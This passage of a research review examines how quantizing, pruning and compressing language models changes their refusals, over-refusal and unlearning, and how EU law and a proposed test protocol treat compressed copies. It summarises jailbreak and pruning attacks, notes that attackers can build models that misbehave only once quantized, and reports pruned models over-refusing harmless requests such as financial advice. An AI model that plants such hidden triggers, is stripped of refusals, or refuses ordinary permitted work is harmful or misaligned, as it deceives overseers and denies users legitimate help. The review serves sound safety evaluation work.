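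Developers usually retrain a model briefly after removing layers, and this can change refusals as much as the pruning did. Dhoka and colleagues retrained each pruned model on answers from its original, using different mixtures of data for the different skills. The table shows the results for Qwen after training on a million tokens. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the balanced score and the refusal rate on harmless requests.

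| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Retrained, equal data for each skill | about 99% | 59% | 70% |
| Retrained, more data for more damaged skills | about 68% | 9% | 80% |
| Retrained, no refusal data | 50% | 6% | 72% |

After retraining on equal shares of data, the pruned model refused as indiscriminately as the original. Leaving out the refusal data nearly eliminated over-refusal but also halved the refusal of unsafe requests, and the balanced score barely changed. SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off. It refused 75% of unsafe requests and 21% of harmless ones after retraining on equal shares, but 43% and 8% after retraining on another mixture.

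The trade-off isn't fixed, though. The mixture that favoured damaged skills gave Qwen its best balanced score, although refusals probably made up only about 5% of the data. If a developer reports only a drop in over-refusal, the model may have become less safe or better balanced, and readers need the refusal rate on unsafe requests to tell which.

### Pruning that adapts to each prompt

Some pruning methods choose which parts of a model to skip while it is running. Probe Pruning runs a small sample of the signals from a batch of prompts a few layers ahead, then skips the channels (columns of a weight matrix) that seem to contribute least. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, worried that this would skip the parts a model needs to refuse. Their version compares the sampled signals with stored averages from harmful and harmless prompts.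 If the signals are closer to the harmful averages, it keeps a reserved share of the channels that are usually active on harmful prompts.

With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57% of the test prompts with this protection, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The paper describes the gain over ordinary pruning as 50%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase was 19 percentage points. For Gemma 3 12B, the relative increase was only 13%.

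Patel and colleagues don't give the refusal rate of the unpruned models on these prompts, so it isn't clear how much refusal ordinary pruning removed. They report how accurately each model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, with the unpruned model's score set at 100%. At 30% pruning, Llama scored 62% with the ordinary method (the paper's text gives about 58%) and 74% with protection. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 82% with the ordinary method and 86% with protection. Protection therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost to pruning.

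Ordinary Probe Pruning is good at finding the channels that a model needs for general accuracy, but on Llama it preserved refusals only 6 points better than random pruning did. Part of the benefit of protection may come from its check for harmful prompts, which acts as a simple detector. Reserving the same number of channels without that check would show how much the choice of channels contributes.

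### Moderate Wanda pruning

The main evidence that ordinary pruning can strengthen refusals comes from Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three chat models with 7 billion weights (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) to 10%, 20% or 30% sparsity, without retraining. They tested the models on 2,250 prompts, which combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates.

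Llama's refusal rate rose with sparsity up to 20%, where it was 8.5% higher on average across five categories of harm. At 30% sparsity, Llama refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed. Before pruning, Llama was the safest of the three and Mistral the least safe, so Hasan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how much safety training a model has had.

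Incoherent answers can't explain the gain. The judge model sorted replies into refusals, correct answers and incomplete answers, and the researchers counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model that produced nonsense would have looked less safe. Llama also kept most of its general ability, as the table shows. The second column gives refusals on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, combined with the same jailbreak templates. The third shows how often an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request succeeded in ten attempts.

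| Sparsity of attention layers | Refusals out of 5,720 | Automated attacks that succeeded, out of 10 | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,699 | 4 | 48.3% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 5,704 | 5 | 48.1% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 5,706 | 4 | 47.5% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 5,695 | 0 | 47.0% | 15.5% |
| 40% | – | 4 | – | – |

These extra tests add little support. The unpruned model already refused 99.6% of the AdvBench prompts, and the best pruned copy refused only seven more. Hasan and colleagues report the drop from four successful attacks to zero as statistically significant (p = 0.03). But Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09, before correcting for the four sparsity levels tested. The automated attacks also succeeded least often at 30% sparsity, where the model had become less resistant to the hand-written jailbreaks.

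The researchers' explanation is that pruning acts as a regularizer, meaning it removes details a model has fitted too closely and so helps it handle unfamiliar text. When processing words in the harmful request, the pruned Llama attended more to the request's other words and less to the surrounding jailbreak text. This effect and the refusal rate both peaked at 20% sparsity. Relative to the bare requests, the jailbreak templates were also less predictable to the pruned model than to the original. The researchers also applied Wanda to simple linear regressions, where it reduced the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, though by at most about 2%.

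This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations in one language model. Hasan and colleagues made only one pruned copy at each sparsity and had no randomly pruned copies for comparison. In Kaya's quantization experiments, random errors changed the rate of harmful compliance in single copies of another Llama model by as much as 7 points. An 8.5% increase from a single pruned copy might therefore be partly due to chance. No one seems to have published an attempt to replicate the result with the same models and prompts.

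### Pruning designed to make models safer

Two groups have pruned models specifically to reduce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model produce harmful text but matter little for ordinary tasks. To reduce harmful answers, they needed to set only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing so few weights doesn't save a useful amount of memory, so the method is a way to study and change behaviour rather than a form of compression.

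When Orgad and colleagues removed targeted weights from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its harmfulness fell by 92% on a test that supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 5 points. When they instead removed the same number of random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network, harmfulness and general ability stayed the same.

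They also compared models at different stages of training. The table shows the share of replies on the same kind of test that contained a refusal or a warning.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 19% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 48% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat | 87% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 23% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat | 40% | 83% |
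| OLMo 3 7B, base | 33% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after instruction training | 46% | 96% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final chat model | 87% | 99% |

Orgad and colleagues summarize this as a rise in refusals for aligned models and a fall for models without alignment training. Refusals rose consistently in the chat models, but the evidence for a fall is weaker, since refusals fell in only three of the seven checkpoints from before chat training (the Mistral base model and two early versions of OLMo). The researchers suggest that Qwen's original training data contained refusals, which would explain why its base models behaved like chat models. Mistral's chat model also doesn't fit the claim well, because its refusals rose even though they describe it as having no explicit safety training.

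More refusals explained only part of the drop in harmful answers. The researchers also tested pruned models with their refusals disabled, and these often produced incoherent text when asked for something harmful. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by 94% in the version of OLMo that had undergone preference training, in which the model learns to favour one reply over another, but by only 39% in the version before that training. Both figures allow a loss of up to 10 points on trivia. In the earlier version, pruning had mainly made the model refuse more.

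Pruning also worsened responses to harmless requests. Llama refused 70% of ordinary requests for financial advice, up from 2%. The two larger Qwen models rarely refused such requests but began to apologize before answering.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed many more weights, about 3% of the model. They adapted Wanda to compare the weights active in unsafe replies with those active in safe ones, and pruned in small steps, checking the model as they went. Mistral 7B Instruct's refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and its share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. However, its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10.

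Over-refusal rose by about 8 points in two larger Mistral models and by 22 points in Gemma 7B. In a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 24.3% and unsafe replies fell from 20.2% to 3.7%. Safety pruning therefore doesn't always work by making a model refuse more of everything. It also worked on a quantized model, reducing unsafe replies from 20.7% to 3.8% in an 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B.

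Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to make refusals less fragile by training models to refuse without relying on the few parts they normally use. They report that the resulting models withstand deliberate pruning attacks much better. The same training might also protect refusals from ordinary compression, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Why the results differ

The best-supported cause is which weights were removed. Two of the experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Its refusals hardly changed when Hasan and colleagues pruned 10% to 30% of its attention weights with ordinary Wanda, but rose by 37 points when Si and colleagues removed 3% of its weights to make it safer. The prompts differed, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable, but the model's refusal rate clearly had room to rise.

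In Llama 2 Chat, pruning only the attention layers increased refusals more than pruning the feed-forward layers or all layers together. About two thirds of the components that Si and colleagues pruned were also in attention layers, in the matrices that produce each layer's output. This suggests that the two methods may have removed the same kind of weight, but nobody has shown that they did.

Calibration data probably affects refusals by determining which weights are removed. If Wanda's calibration text contains no harmful requests, weights that matter only for refusing them will look unimportant. Si and colleagues used nearly the same formula with safe and unsafe replies as the calibration text, and found weights whose removal increased refusals. By this reasoning, ordinary Wanda should weaken refusals, but at 20% sparsity it strengthened them in Llama. A direct test would prune the same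 model to the same sparsity with several calibration texts and count the refusals.

Sparsity affects the results, but the percentages in different papers aren't directly comparable. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama 2 7B, so 20% sparsity in those layers removes only about 6% of the whole model, while removing two of 16 layers deletes every weight in them. When researchers choose which weights to prune for safety, the benefit can peak and then decline as they prune more. Si and colleagues found that 7.5% of Mistral 7B's replies were unsafe when each step pruned 1% of a component, 1.7% when it pruned 10%, and 5.0% when it pruned 20%.

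A model's initial alignment seems to affect how much pruning can increase its refusal. Llama gained more than Vicuna and Mistral under ordinary Wanda, but the three models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of safety training. The OLMo checkpoints are better evidence because they are stages of one model, but they were tested only with targeted pruning. Models with weak initial alignment can still gain a lot, as the Mistral and weakened Llama 3 models did.

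Retraining can hide or reverse any of these effects, and even harmless data can weaken refusals. After Orgad and colleagues trained three unpruned chat models on ordinary instructions, the models gave more harmful answers, with average harmfulness scores between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their safety-pruned copies scored between 0.04 and 0.15 after the same training. A test of a pruned and retrained model therefore needs an unpruned copy with the same retraining to separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining.

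A general loss of ability distorts safety scores after pruning, as it does after quantization. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that heavily compressed models wrote broken English, which automatic judges often classified as harmless. Similarly, when Si and colleagues pruned 3% of Mistral 7B in a single pass, unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 11.2%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 8.1 to 2.7. Patel and colleagues suspect that toxicity fell at their highest pruning levels because the text had become flatter and less coherent. Phrase tests like the one in the layer-removal study make the opposite error and count broken text as unsafe.

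A pruned model's behaviour can change even if it still predicts text well. Rath and Maliakkal tested social bias rather than refusal, using questions that don't give enough information to answer, where the right response is to say so. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, Mistral 7B's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 mini showed almost no increase in stereotyped answers at the same sparsity, even though their perplexity rose more.

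The layer removal result probably matters most to people who want a smaller model, since setting scattered weights to zero saved no storage or time in Rath and Maliakkal's tests on Apple hardware. Layer removal also caused the clearest drop in refusals, though so far only in models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Most safety tests of compression cover general chat models, as *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, so their results may not apply to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

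### Low-rank compression

There is very little evidence on refusal after low-rank compression. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) call *Decomposed Trust* the first comprehensive study of how low-rank compression affects trustworthiness, but it doesn't measure how often models refuse harmful requests. They compressed Llama 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three methods, keeping patterns whose strengths added up to a set share of the original total, such as 70%, 50% or 30%.

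Their ethics test asks a model to label a described action as wrong or not wrong. Compressed models did worse when the prompt contained no examples, and partly recovered when it included some. A jailbreak version adds instructions meant to suppress ethical judgement and counts how often the model labels an immoral action as acceptable. Neither version tests whether a model would help someone carry out the action. Kharinaev and colleagues found with SafetyBench that a model can recognize the safe answer just as well after losing its refusals.

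In the experiment closest to a refusal test, Asante and colleagues put personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, into a conversation and later asked the model to disclose it. Low-rank compression weakened the protection of this information. But the compressed Llama was the base version, which has no refusal training, so the result for that model doesn't show that compression damaged trained refusals.

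As with unlearning, refusals could survive compression or disappear, depending on whether the training added weak patterns or adjusted strong ones. Researchers could test this by compressing a chat model by several amounts and counting its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. They would need a gentler method than the plain truncation that damaged the small unlearned models.

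## How compressed copies are distributed, tested and regulated

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and compress them, so the copy that people run may never have gone through the developer's safety tests. This concern rests on the experiments described so far, not on incidents in which an ordinary compressed copy reproduced unlearned text or stopped refusing. Such incidents would be hard to recognize, because a user who gets a harmful answer from a 4-bit copy rarely has the full-precision model at hand to check whether it would have refused.

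### Who makes the copies

Some developers compress their own models before release. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models mostly in 4 bits, and DeepSeek released V3 in FP8. Companies that host open models may quantize them to serve more customers with the same hardware, and customers can't easily tell from the replies. Volunteers and software companies also convert popular models and upload the results to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

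Common formats for quantized models include GGUF for personal computers, and GPTQ and AWQ for graphics processors. With the bitsandbytes library, a user can quantize a model while loading it, so the compressed copy may never appear online. Counting uploads would understate how many people use compressed models. It would also undercount the versions, since a single GGUF upload often contains several that use different numbers of bits per weight.

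A model's labels don't always match the precision of its files. The Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* has the labels "8-bit precision" and "mxfp4", although MXFP4 is a 4-bit format. The first label probably appears because the files pack two 4-bit weights into each 8-bit number. Conversions of the same model can also differ in precision. A GGUF version from the group behind llama.cpp stores the embeddings at 8 bits, while one from the software company Unsloth stores them at 16.

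### A model tested in the form it shipped

The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a useful test case because their developer, OpenAI, did the quantization itself. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only four of them for each token. OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it quantized the expert weights to MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. MXFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale shared by every 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight.

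In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the experts hold more than 90% of the weights. At 16 bits, the larger model's 117 billion weights would fill about 234 gigabytes, but the released version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. According to SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b*, OpenAI did not quantize the attention layers, embeddings, output layer or router (which chooses the experts).

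OpenAI ran all its evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantization as the released weights, according to the *gpt-oss* README. The README doesn't mention safety tests separately, but if "all" includes them, OpenAI tested safety at the precision it shipped, and users of the released weights don't have to guess whether rounding changed the refusals. Quantizing during post-training should also help preserve refusals, for the same reason that quantization-aware training does. Users have less reason to compress the model further if it already fits on their hardware.

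These benefits shrink once someone changes the file. A conversion may quantize the attention layers, which OpenAI left unquantized. In Llama 2 Chat, pruning only the attention layers changed refusals more than pruning other layers did.

Unlearning applied to gpt-oss after release could also be unusually fragile. The published expert weights lie exactly on MXFP4 levels, so if someone unlearns with small updates and converts the result back with the same scales, most of the updated weights would return to their original values. This is only a prediction for gpt-oss, but rounding erased small updates to the ternary Falcon-E model in much the same way.

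Some of OpenAI's other precautions depend less on precision. The company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the original training data, and rounding can't bring back what a model never learned. It also fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability. If so, a model that accidentally loses refusals through rounding is unlikely to cross it. The argument doesn't cover less severe harms, such as bad advice to someone in crisis, or the return of copyrighted text.

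OpenAI expects the people who build on gpt-oss to make their own decisions about safety. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers models meant for checking content against a written policy. OpenAI advises against using these models as chatbots, but it still tested them that way because anyone who downloads them could do so. The same reasoning supports testing an open model at the precisions its users are likely to choose.

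### Does quantizing a model make someone its provider?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The provider is the person or organization that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

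Someone who only quantizes another company's model almost certainly doesn't become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

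Quantization falls far below that threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, so a third would be 700,000 hours. GPTQ quantized a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours, which is more than 100,000 times less, though the processors were different. Pruning a model and then retraining it for a long time could reach the threshold, but a brief repair after pruning would not.

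The criterion suits fine-tuning better than compression because it measures how much training someone has done, and rounding can change a model's refusals without any training. If a quantized copy lost most of its refusals, that might arguably count as a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests otherwise, because it says modifiers count as providers only in exceptional cases and mentions only the computation threshold. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

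By contrast, when a developer quantizes its own model, the 4-bit version presumably counts as the same model, because the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The developer can't avoid its duties by calling the version a new model, and it must keep the documentation up to date unless an exemption for open-source models applies.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers to meet these duties. Companies that sign the code commit to safety measures that suit how they release and distribute a model. They also report how risks and safety measures differ between the versions they offer, and test models under conditions that match their expected use.

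None of the three commitments specifies a number of bits, but a company that publishes weights can expect people to quantize them, so the commitments can reasonably be read to include tests at common precisions. The code, by Samwald and colleagues, also waives independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition, which a quantized copy would usually meet, is that the model scores no higher than the assessed one on relevant benchmarks. But a copy can stop refusing some requests while its benchmark scores hold steady or fall. Another condition is that no known difference, including in safety measures, would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and a company would need refusal tests to show that.

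These extra duties probably don't apply to most of the models in the experiments described so far. The main training run for gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold, since 2.1 million H100 hours come to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations even at the chip's full 16-bit speed, which real training doesn't reach. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights usually need far less computation.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become the provider of the modified system. A company that turned a quantized chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become a provider because of the new use rather than the quantization.

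### Erasure requests

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't settle a company's duties under data protection or copyright law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have an organization erase their personal data. If the organization has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to notify others processing the data of the request. The article doesn't mention model weights or precision, and people can dispute whether a model's weights contain personal data.

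Khan and Sohel go much further than the text of the law, concluding that current tests can certify models that "provably violate privacy" after ordinary quantization. In one of their examples, a regulator audits a model at 16 bits while the company runs it at 4. This concern is reasonable, because the audit would examine different weights from the ones in use. But their experiments don't prove that anyone broke the law. The authors described in TOFU are fictional and have no privacy rights, and the recovery disappeared in Khan and Sohel's test with merged adapters and real NF4.

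Suppose a company's full-precision model no longer reproduces a person's data after unlearning, but its 4-bit copy still does. If customers use the 4-bit copy, the company would have trouble arguing that it had erased the data. It might respond by deleting that copy, filtering its output, or repeating the unlearning and testing the result, though a filter would leave the data in the weights. The legal position is less clear if the company published only the full-precision weights and someone else made the 4-bit copy. That person may also have duties, and the company may have to pass on the erasure request. These are inferences from Article 17 of the GDPR, not settled rules.

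The guidelines include one concession on unlearning. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 don't have to retrain those models or make them unlearn where this isn't possible for past actions, or where recovering missing information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases. The concession applies to duties under the AI Act, so it wouldn't by itself release a provider from an erasure request or a copyright claim.

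### A test protocol

Li and colleagues, who studied models for phones and other local hardware, argue that developers should evaluate security on the version they deploy. In practice, that means running the same tests on every version they release. The protocol below does this and adds the controls that earlier experiments lacked.

| Test | What to measure | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Written answers, verbatim text and answer probabilities on the forget set | A retrained model and the original model, both compressed in the same way |
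| Retain | The same measures on data to keep, plus general ability | The original model, compressed in the same way |
| Refusal | Refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies to harmful requests | The full-precision release |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests, some worded like harmful ones | The full-precision release |

Evaluators should report the exact file, compression method, number of bits or sparsity, group size, calibration text and software with each result. They should also keep the prompts, conversation format and grading the same across versions. Otherwise a change in software could be mistaken for an effect of rounding, as may have happened with some AWQ and GPTQ copies in Kadadekar's survey. A person should also read a random sample of the replies to check the automatic grading.

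The tests need enough requests to separate a real shift from chance. Suppose that a model loses *b* refusals and gains *c* when someone quantizes it, out of *n* requests. The change in the refusal rate is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and if the true change is zero, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

A test with 100 requests has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the outcome changes on 12% of requests, which is within the range Kaya found for 4-bit copies. With 1,000 requests, the margin is about 2 points. Testing six copies in four ways produces 24 comparisons, so at the usual 5% significance level about one would look significant by chance. Developers should therefore correct for the number of tests and decide in advance how large a change would stop a release.

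They should also report the direction of each change. Li and colleagues stress that compression can make a model more or less secure, but their formula for "security drift" takes the absolute difference between two scores, which hides the direction. A 10-point rise in the refusal rate requires a check for over-refusal, while a 10-point fall may require a different format.

Khan and Sohel propose a smaller set of extra measurements: forget accuracy at 8 and 4 bits, retain accuracy at 4 bits, and the average and spread of 4-bit forget accuracy over at least three random seeds. They say none of these requires retraining, which is true for tests on a finished model, but each new seed requires running the unlearning again. They also treat any 8-bit forget accuracy above zero as a warning sign. A model can guess some answers correctly without having learned them, so a compressed model retrained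 without the forget data is a better standard than zero or the fixed limit in their durability certificate.

### Costs and limits

Running the tests takes little compute compared with training a model. Suppose a developer tests six copies with 2,000 prompts each, and replies average 300 tokens. The copies would generate 3.6 million tokens, which would take an hour at an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second. Grading the replies with a judge model would add to that time. Human checks would take longer. At one minute per reply, a person would need 20 hours to check 200 replies from each copy.

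Producing the retrained model takes the most compute, and for gpt-oss-120b it could take another 2.1 million processor-hours. Testers can use less compute by instead fine-tuning one copy of the model on invented material, making it unlearn that material, and compressing it alongside a copy that never saw it. This tests whether the unlearning method survives compression, but it doesn't prove that the developer removed the real data, which the model may have learned much more thoroughly.

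Developers can't test every compressed copy that others might make. Four quantization methods, five bit widths, three group sizes and three calibration texts give 180 combinations, before anyone prunes or fine-tunes the model. Attackers can also build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, so if a model comes from an untrusted source, full-precision tests are weak evidence of how its compressed copies will behave.

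A developer can still publish an official copy in each of the most popular formats, as OpenAI did with MXFP4. It can also publish its harmless test prompts, grading code and scores, and give the sensitive prompts to trusted testers. Volunteers and hosting companies could then run much of the same protocol on their own copies. The AI Act's rules for model providers probably don't require them to, so whether they do will depend mostly on how easy the tests are to run and whether users or platforms ask for the results.
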